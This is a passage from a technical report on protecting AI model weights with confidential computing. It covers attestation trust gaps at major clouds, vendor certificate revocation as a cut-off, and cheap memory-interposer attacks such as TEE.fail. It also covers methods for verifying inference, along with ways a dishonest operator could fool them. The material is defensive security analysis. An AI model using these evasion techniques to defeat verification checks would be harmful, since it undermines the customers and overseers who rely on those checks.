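Compelling both the operator and the chip vendor would still be harder than compelling the operator alone. A cloud company that receives a demand for data under the US CLOUD Act can disclose nothing readable if it holds only encrypted data. To read the data, the government would have to make the chip vendor sign something false. It is unclear whether American law allows that. In 2016, the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought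 the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court settled the question. A secret arrangement would avoid the courts, as the CIA's ownership of Crypto AG did.

Attestation therefore protects best against people who have no influence over the vendor, such as a dishonest administrator, a thief or the police of a host state. It is weakest where the laboratory fears the American government and rents American chips from an American company. Moving to a European-owned operator would strengthen the protection, because Washington could then directly pressure the vendor but not the company running the machines. This is an argument for the European Union's ownership rules that does not depend on cut-offs.

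The assumption fails completely if one company is both vendor and operator. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, another kind of confidential environment, depend on Amazon's hardware and software. Customers who use them can rely only on Amazon's assurances and whatever outside audits Amazon allows.

Physical access raises a similar problem. In *C8s*, Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe a product from their own company. Its design assumes that the cloud company's software is hostile, but that whoever houses the machines will not tamper with them. The authors acknowledge that the cloud company usually houses the machines itself.

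### What the big cloud companies let customers check

In theory, the customer has to trust only the chip vendor. In *SoK*, Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) examined whether this was true of five services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Four were confidential virtual machines, and one ran containers (packaged programs) inside such machines.

| Service | Start-up firmware | Main gap | Whom the customer must trust |
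|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft virtual machine on AMD | Closed | Microsoft's software fetches the hardware report once, at start-up, and stores it | AMD and Microsoft |
| Microsoft containers on AMD | Closed | Closed Microsoft software enforces the customer's rules | AMD and Microsoft |
| Amazon virtual machine on AMD | Open | Amazon modifies the customer's system image before launch | AMD and Amazon |
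| Google virtual machine on AMD | Closed | The hardware report does not cover the operating system | AMD and Google |
| Google virtual machine on Intel | Closed | The same closed firmware records what loads after it | Intel and Google |

All five required customers to trust someone besides the chip vendor. Where the firmware was closed, customers could compare its hash only with a value that the cloud company supplied. A match confirms that the machine runs the company's firmware, but not what that firmware does.

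Amazon did better on this point. Its firmware is open source, so a customer can build it independently and check that the hash matches. But the measurement in the hardware report covered only the firmware. Amazon's closed tool changed the customer's operating system image before launch, and the customer could not retrieve the changed version.

Customers using Microsoft's virtual machine could not confirm that its hardware report was fresh. Microsoft's software had requested the report when the machine started, so customers could not put a new random number into it. Microsoft offered a closed-source verifier that accepted a random number, but this proved only that the verifier's answer was new. Customers could use a different verifier, but it would receive the same stored report.

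Only Google's service on Intel chips gave each virtual machine a unique identity at start-up. The researchers warn that a customer of the other services might check one machine and then unknowingly use another that somebody had tampered with.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that these gaps contradict the companies' claims to offer confidential computing and, strictly speaking, make the products superfluous. That is fair for a laboratory worried about an order to the cloud company itself, because the company writes the software that the laboratory cannot check. But the products are still useful against thieves or a single dishonest employee, who would have to get altered firmware into the company's official release.

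The study describes the services as of early 2025 and covers CPUs, not GPUs. Microsoft was already developing an open-source version of its layer. Several of the researchers work for a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, which sells competing cloud services, but their findings are specific enough that the three companies could rebut any errors.

Google's more recent pilot still had this problem. Trask and colleagues, many of them Google employees, ran the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 in Google's cloud, so that outside evaluators could test the model without showing Google their questions. Google published the reference values and source code for the operating system, but outsiders could not reproduce the individual builds, because that requires Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to trust Google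 to confirm that their questions were hidden from it. The evaluators also could not inspect all of the model's code, and they accepted the arrangement knowing this.

### A revoked certificate as a cut-off

Attestation also gives the vendor a new way to interrupt the laboratory's work without disabling the chips. If the laboratory releases its key only after a successful check, anyone who can make the check fail can stop new machines from starting the model.

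Nvidia's verifier, the Remote Attestation Service, runs in the cloud. Intel's verifier can check a processor and a GPU together, but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia by default. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no result for either chip. Intel strongly recommends an Nvidia access key for production work, because Nvidia does not guarantee the service without one. Nvidia could presumably withdraw that key from a customer it no longer wanted to serve.

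Revocation is more selective. A separate Nvidia service reports whether a certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The example response in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours. If a GPU's certificate has been revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If Nvidia revokes the certificate for a driver or VBIOS version, the user has to switch to another version.

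Certificates can also expire without anyone revoking them. In a sample result that Intel publishes for a Blackwell GPU, the GPU's own certificates last until the year 9999, but those for the driver and VBIOS reference values expire in late 2027. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists expired certificates and similar data among the tests that "must fail closed", meaning that the system withholds the key. A vendor could therefore impose a cut-off without announcing it, by no longer issuing new reference values.

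Machines that already have the key keep working until they restart. If each machine restarts once every 30 days on average, at random times, about half would need a new key within three weeks, and only 37 per cent would still be running without one after a month. Revocation would work more slowly than suspending an account, but much faster than waiting for chips to break.

The laboratory controls its own key service, so it can ignore a revocation and release the key anyway. Doing so is risky, because vendors revoke certificates for good reasons, such as a stolen signing key or firmware with a serious flaw. If the laboratory cannot tell whether Nvidia revoked a certificate for security or political reasons, it has to choose between stopping work and possibly sending its weights to an unsafe machine. Nobody has publicly shown that a vendor has revoked certificates to punish a customer.

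A ministry that runs somebody else's closed model could be in a worse position. The model's developer can send the ministry encrypted weights and let them run only on machines that pass attestation. Birkholz and colleagues give a similar example, and count the customer among those who might try to steal the model. Unlike an open model, the closed model needs a decryption key when the ministry's machines restart, and the developer can refuse to provide it if it controls the key service. The ministry would own the chips and the building, but an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 could still stop the model from running.

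Remote verification also gives the vendor information about the buyer. Nvidia states that its service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. Nvidia therefore learns which chip is being checked and roughly where the request came from, which is much of the information American lawmakers want from location checks.

### Verifying locally and holding the keys

A buyer can run the verifier on its own computer instead of relying on the vendor's cloud service to check the evidence. Nvidia offers software for this, and anyone can download the reference values, as an IETF wiki page explains. The buyer can keep copies of these values, and Nvidia's signature protects them from tampering.

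The local verifier still contacts Nvidia for reference values and certificate status, according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, although Nvidia's *Integration Options* advertises "zero network dependencies after initial setup". Intel describes the same dependence in its own version. A buyer should treat local verification as protection against an outage of Nvidia's verifier, but not against revocation.

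For sites without a network connection, Nvidia sells Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the buyer's premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* states that access requires an agreement with Nvidia. A buyer that already has a copy could probably keep using it for some time after a dispute began. How long would depend on how old the data can get before the buyer's verifier rejects it.

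Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* describes how an owner can prepare for the processor's attestation by downloading AMD's certificates on a connected computer and carrying them to an isolated one. The owner also has to store AMD's revocation list, because Anjuna's software checks it at every attestation.

Birkholz and colleagues describe a stronger option. The buyer can record the keys of its own chips and accept only those, or run its own endorser, instead of accepting every chip that the vendor endorses. This suits the ministry, which knows what machines are in its locked room. It would also help the laboratory against a false certificate, because a key invented later would not be on its list. But it would not help if the vendor had kept a copy of a real chip's secret. AMD's signing keys also change with the firmware version, so a buyer would have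 to record new ones after many updates.

Where the buyer keeps the key to its weights matters as much as who verifies the report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the laboratory's administrator account can change the release policy and decrypt the weights.
- A key service on the laboratory's own machine removes that risk. The laboratory then has to build and secure the service, protect its connection to the data centre and check reports correctly, all of which are easy to get wrong.
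- A key service inside the trusted execution environment can create the key there and never let it out. It is hard to build, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

A laboratory that distrusts its operator is usually best off keeping the key on a machine of its own. It can keep that machine offline except when a virtual machine needs to start, and it can refuse to release the key if relations with the operator get worse. Refusing does not take back a key it has already released, so machines that have the key can keep running the model until somebody switches them off.

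The default settings can reduce this independence. Trustee, an open-source key service that a buyer can run itself, sends GPU evidence to Nvidia's remote verifier unless the buyer changes the configuration, according to Nvidia's *Attestation*.

Even with these measures, the buyer must still trust the vendor, because the vendor's key is used to authenticate the chip when the buyer first records it. Only chips that also carry the buyer's own root key would change that, and a later section discusses them. Until such chips are available, the laboratory and the ministry should plan differently for a failure of certificate checks. The laboratory's machines are in somebody else's building, so it should withhold the key and accept the interruption. The ministry controls physical access to its machines, so it can more safely keep running on the last reference values it trusted.

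## Physical attacks on attestation

The laboratory does not trust the operator, but the operator has physical possession of the laboratory's machines. A confidential virtual machine keeps the operator's software out of protected memory, but a technician can still open the server and attach equipment to it. In 2025, researchers published three attacks of this kind that used equipment costing between about $50 and $1,000.

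The ministry is in the opposite position, because an outsider would have to get into its locked room before attacking the hardware. But if the ministry runs someone else's closed model, the developer has to worry that the ministry will open the server's case and tamper with the hardware.

### What the vendors leave out

Intel and AMD encrypt a server's memory, which protects against a thief who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that neither company promises to stop someone who attaches a device to a running server. Intel (2025) states that its encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and "no integrity or anti-replay protection", and that it said so in 2021. AMD excludes physical attacks from the threats that SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines, is designed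 to stop.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic physical attacks" among the threats Nvidia wants to stop, such as devices that read the memory or the link between processor and GPU. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks. It also leaves the processor's vendor to secure whatever the virtual machine keeps in ordinary memory, so Nvidia's goal there depends on Intel and AMD, which exclude such attacks from the threats they defend against.

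Buyers could easily miss these exclusions. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that all three companies promoted the technology for servers in remote places, where physical access is a leading threat. It describes assurances from more than a dozen other organisations as confusing, misleading or false.

### Four attacks on memory

BadRAM, from 2024, made two memory addresses refer to the same location in memory. The three later attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

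| Attack | Target | Equipment | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | The memory modules | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, which protects single programs, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A memory slot | A signing key in under 45 minutes, then forged reports |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | A memory slot | Reading and changing SGX memory, and a break in SEV-SNP |
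| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX (for virtual machines) and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | A memory slot and control of the operating system | Forged Intel reports, and keys from a program on AMD |

Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers worked on both BadRAM and Battering RAM. Battering RAM then bypassed a check for duplicate addresses that runs when the server starts.

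TEE.fail matters most to the laboratory because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts in *TEE.fail*. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes. The server's operator already has that control, while an outsider would need a second break-in to get it.

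On Intel machines, the team extracted a key that let them sign false attestation reports. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a customer would have had no reason to reject it. AMD keeps its attestation key out of main memory, and its newest processors also hide encrypted memory from the operator's software. The team still extracted signing keys from a program running inside an AMD confidential virtual machine.

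Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope and lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption, so the affected servers will remain vulnerable for as long as they run. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations.

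### Equal data, equal ciphertext

These processors encrypt each block of memory with a key k that stays the same while the machine runs, and mix in the block's address:

ciphertext = E(k, address, data)

Writing the same data to the same memory address again produces the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the ciphertext directly, but can see when it recurs and build a dictionary of what some ciphertexts mean. This matters most when the data has only a few possible values. WireTap and TEE.fail both rely on this repetition.

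The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor cannot distinguish the latest ciphertext from an older one. If an attacker restores an older one, it decrypts normally and the program continues with out-of-date data. Attacks that make two addresses share one place in memory, such as Battering RAM, exploit this.

The processor can remove both weaknesses by using a counter that changes with every write and storing a check value that exposes any alteration. Nvidia protects messages between the processor and the GPU in a similar way, so repeated data looks different each time and the receiver rejects old messages. Intel's earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, did this for memory but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel dropped the counter in the server version so that it could protect up to a terabyte.

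### How a processor key defeats GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues did not need to break an Nvidia chip, because the laboratory relies on the virtual machine to collect the GPU's report, and only the processor's report shows that the right software collected it.

An operator with a stolen Intel key can sign a processor report that describes the laboratory's exact system image while the server runs something else. The operator can then add a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. All the signatures are valid, so the laboratory releases the decryption key for its weights. The researchers passed Nvidia's attestation this way while running programs, including a front end for a language model, without any protection.

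The stolen key can also sign reports for other machines. An attacker could buy one server, extract its key and use that key to imitate a whole data centre. The laboratory can prevent this by accepting only chips on a list it keeps. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from, so a key from an unlisted chip fails the check. The list does not help if somebody attacks a listed machine. Meta said that its WhatsApp servers had protections against impersonation by TEE.fail attackers, but did not dispute that the attack could still extract information from them.

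### Attacks and fixes in 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that uses software alone, without an interposer, to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Those keys depend on the firmware version, so an attacker with the secret could presumably sign as if the chip had newer firmware than it does. The laboratory can refuse to use Milan, which came out in 2021, but refusing every processor that TEE.fail affects would leave it with almost no current servers.

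Other software flaws are easier to recover from. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) lists five vulnerabilities, the worst of which let the operator's software take full control of a confidential virtual machine. Intel sent out fixes between September and December 2025. It planned that, once the flaws became public in February, customers could use attestation to check whether a machine had the fixes.

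Current hardware closes some physical gaps. Intel's 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 offer an integrity mode that makes attacks like Battering RAM harder. But Intel lists both as affected by TEE.fail, because checking for altered data doesn't stop identical data from producing identical ciphertext. Nvidia's Blackwell encrypts traffic between GPUs, which eight-GPU Hopper systems leave unencrypted in confidential mode. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic.

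### Proof that a machine stands in a known data centre

Installing an interposer requires access to the building, so reliable evidence of who holds the machine would offer indirect protection. Location checks for export control show roughly where a chip is, but not whose technicians can open the server. Several schemes are meant to fill this gap.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limit |
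|---|---|---|
| AMD's keys for cloud companies | AMD, for a cloud company enrolled with it | AMD processors only, and AMD keeps the seed |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The owner or cloud company | Intel processors only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | The buyer must trust that organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through a separate security chip | Adds about 0.3 to 0.55 seconds and another component to attack |
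| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Somebody has to verify each processor |

TEE Anchor is the simplest. The organisation signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the buyer checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence. In Sakurai's tests, this added about five milliseconds. The organisation can also revoke the certificate without waiting for the vendor.

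Intel's scheme is similar. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) recommends short validity periods because the endorsement has no built-in means of revocation, but Intel's tool defaults to five years. If the owner sold a server after two years, its endorsement could still look valid for another three unless the buyer checked a separate revocation list.

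*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Google's standard confidential virtual machines came with no signed statement of who held the hardware. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own Intel server and get an attestation report that looked like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

All these schemes require trust in whoever runs the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues treat the cloud company as disinterested, because it would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking a customer's machine than it could gain. That is plausible if the company decides for itself, but much less so if a government secretly compels it. Sakurai's scheme does not cover attackers inside the trusted organisation.

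Proof that the machines are in Amazon's building is useful to a laboratory that rents from an unknown reseller. But if the laboratory fears Amazon itself, or an American order to Amazon, the proof only confirms that Amazon has the machines.

The developer of a closed model could demand the same proof from the ministry before sending its weights. If the developer did not trust the ministry's building, the ministry would have to run the model in a cloud the developer trusted, and the cloud's operator or a government could then cut off its access.

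### Neutral hosts, seals and inspections

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, describes a service that audits secret software for a suspicious customer, and proposes that a third party with no reason to attack either side should provide the machine. Imamura suggests cloud companies as hosts. They may well be neutral between two businesses, but an American cloud company is not neutral between a foreign laboratory and the US government.

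A host in a third country might be better, although Crypto AG was based in Switzerland and was still secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence. The laboratory would therefore need evidence about the host's owners, staff and government. If several hosts each have a full copy of the weights, secrecy is weaker because any one of them could leak it.

If someone opens a tamper-evident enclosure, the laboratory finds out only when a person it trusts checks the seal. By then the weights may be gone, since published times for the TEE.fail attack range from three to about 15 minutes. Technicians also have to open servers for repairs, which gives them an innocent explanation for a broken seal.

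An enclosure that erases the keys when opened would protect the weights better. It would have to surround both the processor and the memory without trapping heat, and a false alarm would stop the machine. Some researchers, including those in one four-year programme, are trying to build this protection into the chip by deriving keys from its tiny physical variations. Probing the chip tends to destroy these keys.

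Occasional inspections would catch very little. If an interposer is in place for an hour, an inspector who makes one brief visit a month at a random time has about a 1 in 720 chance of finding it. Continuous video works better if the laboratory controls the cameras and the operator can't edit the recordings. The laboratory could also keep its own servers in a locked cage with its own guards. It would then be almost as well protected as the ministry, but it would lose the convenience of renting machines by the hour.

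Memory encryption with integrity and freshness is the best remedy against a hostile operator, because it does not depend on the operator's honesty. It requires new processors, and Chuang and colleagues say that making it work at server scale needs more research. Other physical attacks would still be possible, such as disturbing the chip to cause errors, but these are generally harder to carry out.

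### What a valid report is worth

A valid attestation report protects well against a casual insider. An administrator who cannot enter the server room sees only encrypted data, and a technician who does not control the operating system cannot carry out the TEE.fail attack. A large cloud company can give these jobs to different people, and its guards and access controls make it hard to bring in equipment unnoticed.

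An attestation report gives little assurance of secrecy against a hostile operator. The operator could extract a key from one of the laboratory's listed machines during a supposed repair, and the laboratory would notice only a restart. If the laboratory rents 1,000 servers that each restart about once a month, it sees more than 30 restarts a day, so one more would be unlikely to stand out. The operator would still need several people to keep quiet, which is easier in a small company. The largest cloud companies have less use for an interposer because they supply start-up software that customers cannot fully verify, and changing that software would be more discreet.

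If the host state's police raid the building, they will normally have to switch a server off to fit an interposer, which erases the keys in its memory. The laboratory should immediately remove the seized chips from its list, or its key service might send them the keys again. If the state works secretly through the operator, the laboratory gets no warning. The United States could also try to compel the vendor to sign a false report, which would not require a physical attack.

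Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, said its purpose was "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs under $1,000, so most of the expense is now in finding people to carry it out and keeping them quiet. That may be enough to deter a routine demand for a customer's files, but it is unlikely to deter a state that badly wants a particular model. A laboratory with such a model should keep the weights out of any data centre that state can reach.

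## Checking the computation without trusting the chip

The laboratory can also check the machine's answers without relying on its credentials. If a second computer that the operator has never touched runs the same model on the same prompt and gets the same result, neither a forged attestation report nor a Trojan has affected that answer. The ministry can check its own accelerators in the same way. Both buyers have the copy of the weights and the record of prompts and answers that the check requires.

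### Recomputing a random sample

Recomputing every answer would take a second data centre, so the laboratory recomputes a random sample. If it checks a fraction f of the answers and the operator has altered m of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If the laboratory checks 1 per cent of answers, chosen at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that altered 300 answers, a 63 per cent chance if the operator altered 100, and a 1 per cent chance if it altered one. Sampling therefore works well against an operator that serves a cheaper model all day, but poorly against one that softens a few translations a year.

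The ministry could sample unevenly, recomputing every translation that its negotiators will rely on and 1 per cent of the rest. It would need to know in advance which translations matter and wait for the check before acting on them.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) applies the earlier formula for sampling chips to false answers. The chance of catching a false answer depends on the number of checks and the proportion of answers that are false, but not on the total number of answers. About 3,000 checks give a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsifies one answer in 1,000, whether the laboratory serves a million answers a day or a billion.

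The laboratory must choose the sample after the operator has delivered the answers, and the operator must not be able to predict the choice. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) tested a scheme in which the operator's own records determined which parts of a computation the auditor would check. A cheating operator could falsify a record, see which parts would be checked, and try again until the false parts were not among them. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small language model. The laboratory can prevent this by choosing the sample with random numbers that it draws itself after receiving the answers.

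The auditor also needs to know what customers received, because an operator could send a customer an altered answer and log the original. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the auditor send requests that look like any other user's. Customers could also send back some of their answers for checking.

### Freivalds' check

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheap way to check such a product in 1977. Suppose a suspect chip claims that C = AB. The checker picks a column of random numbers, r, and tests whether

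A(Br) = Cr

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the chip returns C, with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 2), Br is (17, 23) and A(Br) is (63, 143), while Cr is (63, 145). The second numbers differ, so the chip's product is wrong. Choosing r = (1, 0) would have missed the error, because it multiplies the wrong entry by zero.

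Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, while the test takes 3n². For 8,192-by-8,192 matrices, that is about 550 billion multiplications against 200 million, so the ordinary method needs roughly 2,700 times as many as the test.

If the checker draws each entry of r from a set of |S| possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|S|. It passes only if its errors cancel exactly in Cr, and once the other entries of r are fixed, at most one value of the remaining entry makes them cancel. Repeating the test k times with new random numbers lowers the bound to 1/|S|^k.

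The saving is smaller in practice because chips are less efficient at multiplying a matrix by a single column. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that ten repetitions of the check, run one after another, took 3 to 12 per cent as long as the multiplication itself, even for matrices of 16,384 rows or more. By operation count, they should have taken 0.2 per cent. Running all ten together was six or seven times faster on an H100.

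*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied the check to neural networks. A trusted execution environment on an Intel processor sent the matrix work to an untrusted GPU, checked each result and did the remaining steps itself. In one image classifier, these were about 1.5 per cent of the computation. The system processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as the trusted environment could alone.

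The check saves nothing when the suspect chip multiplies a matrix by a single column, as *Maverick* (2026) points out, because the test then costs as much as the original calculation. A language model does mostly this kind of work when it writes one answer at a time. Tramèr and Boneh's remedy uses the fact that weights don't change between requests. The checker picks a secret column s and computes Ws once for each weight matrix W. For any later input x and claimed output y = xW, it tests whether

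y · s = x · (Ws)

This takes 2n multiplications instead of n². The checker must keep s secret, or the chip could return a wrong answer designed to pass.

A bigger obstacle for the laboratory is that the checker needs the inputs and outputs of every layer. In Slalom, these came to more than 50 megabytes for one image, which is manageable between two chips in the same server but not between continents. Freivalds' check therefore suits the ministry better, because the ministry can put the checking computer beside its accelerators.

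The error bound also assumes exact arithmetic. Slalom converted weights and inputs to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most current models use floating-point numbers, and rounding makes even a correct product fail an exact test. The usual solution is to allow a tolerance based on honest runs. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), the tolerance for an Nvidia Blackwell GPU was about 0.0006. A deliberately corrupted product exceeded it, with a discrepancy of 0.0020, but an alteration small enough to stay within the tolerance would have passed.

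### Why honest chips disagree

A floating-point number has a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. With three digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each step rounds down, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01. A GPU adds thousands of products in parallel, in an order that depends on its circuits, its software and the batch size (how many requests it processes together). Chips also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials. In one of Cankaya's tests, switching to another version of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 per cent.

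Such differences can change the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide which one it picks. Everything after that token may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts.

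A checker that wrote its own answer would therefore often disagree with an honest operator. The checker instead feeds the operator's text through its own copy of the model and compares each token with that copy's output. This is also faster than writing an answer, often three to five times as fast, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

### Telling rounding from tampering

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator records a fingerprint of the model's internal state. For every 32 tokens, the operator's software takes the 128 largest numbers in the last layer, because rounding affects these least, and packs them into 258 bytes, compared with 262,000 bytes for the full set. The checker recomputes them and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 have a different exponent, or if their fractions differ too much.

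In tests with different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed when the operator was honest. At least 67 differed when the operator had added a hidden instruction, and at least 125 when it had used another model. The method raised no false alarms and missed none of the changes tested. But each comparison of GPUs covered only about 1,200 answers, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.25 per cent. A ministry that checked 3,000 answers a day might then see seven false alarms a day. Ong and colleagues also expect slight changes to a prompt or the weights to be much harder to detect.

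An operator can get round TOPLOC. The fingerprint shows that the real model would produce these internal numbers if given this prompt and this text, but, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, it does not show that the model wrote the text. An operator could use a hidden instruction to produce a softened translation, run the real model over the result, and record a valid fingerprint. A company trying to save money would have little reason to run this extra pass, but a government that wants to change a translation would hardly mind the cost.

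Token-DiFR, one of the two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, also checks the choice of tokens. Models usually choose partly at random, but software generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed. If the checker knows the seed, it can work out which token the operator should have chosen. For each possible token, it computes

score = logit + T × noise

The logit reflects how likely the token is under the model, T is the temperature (a setting for how random the choice is), and the noise comes from the seed. The model should output the token with the highest score. If the operator chose a different token, the gap between the two scores measures the disagreement. Rounding mostly causes small gaps where two tokens nearly tie, while a different model causes more and larger gaps. With honest operators, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

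At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Token-DiFR distinguished a model compressed to four bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a milder change, the compression of the model's working memory to eight bits. Like TOPLOC, the team's other method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal numbers. It detected the four-bit model within two tokens and sent 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier fingerprints, but it can't check the choice of tokens either.

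When cheating is rare, a test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. If the operator tampers with one batch of answers in 1,000 and the test always catches it, the laboratory would get about ten false alarms for every true one. Testing more batches can show whether the operator is using a cheaper model all the time, but it can't confirm that a single answer was edited, because the other batches were not tampered with.

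The tolerance also has to cover every kind of machine an honest operator might use. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two generations of Nvidia GPU, Token-DiFR could no longer reliably detect a slightly raised sampling temperature in one of their three models, though it could when the checker used the same GPU and software as the operator. Both teams tested only Nvidia GPUs, and checking on another vendor's chips would probably require an even wider tolerance.

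### Removing the tolerance

Two approaches try to eliminate rounding differences. *EigenAI* (2026) makes the operator's software produce the same result every time, so that checkers can require an exact match, and uses this to settle disputes between independent checkers. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at normal speed, then verifies it and redoes any tokens that rounding changed.

The other approach leaves the operator's software alone and reproduces its rounding. *Hawkeye* (2026) does this for the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs. Cankaya goes further with a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates each rounding step of the GPU and its software. Its results for one type of layer in a 4-billion-parameter model matched those of an H100 and three other Nvidia GPUs in every bit. They also matched for all of about 71 million numbers from an attention layer, which relates tokens to one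 another.

For this check to work, the operator has to report the GPU model, the exact weights, how it divided the work among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. It can lie about these, but a lie that affects the arithmetic will produce a mismatch. Instead of sending all the internal numbers, the operator can send a hash of one set from late in the computation, because almost any earlier change would change the hash.

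Exact comparison prevents an operator from passing off a changed computation as rounding error. It should also work against a Trojan like the one that swaps 30 weights inside the chip. That Trojan leaves ordinary answers correct, but the swapped weights change some internal numbers for almost every input, so a checker that compares those numbers could detect the swap without encountering the trigger.

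Cankaya's emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Exact comparison also fails with software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. Few programs for running models still do this, but training software does it more often, so the laboratory can check its model's answers more easily than its training runs.

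### Proofs that need no weights

All these methods require the checker to have the weights, or at least values computed from them. A customer of a closed model has neither. The operator can use a zero-knowledge proof of inference to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model.

The operator first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, it commits to the intermediate numbers, then proves that the equations connecting them hold at random points it could not predict. As with Freivalds' check, a false claim almost never passes. The proof is still reliable if every chip in the data centre has a Trojan, because a wrong result would not satisfy the equations. The customer has to trust the mathematics, the published commitment and the computer that checks the proof.

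These proofs have become much faster. zkLLM, an academic system from 2024, took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg also describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system for a much larger model. Lim and Yong prove only a sample of the computation.

| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights |
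|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One full pass | 803 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 16 billion used per token | A pass over 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on one GPU, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 s on ordinary processors | No |

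Proving a model's computation still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves, and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, with slowdowns of 10 to 1,000 times where developers reported them.

Sable's proof is 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. A 192-core server processor could recompute the same tokens in about 16 seconds, based on Cankaya's figures for processor speed. The proof saves the checker a lot of work, but producing it takes the operator much more work than it saves, so a buyer that has the weights is better off recomputing the tokens.

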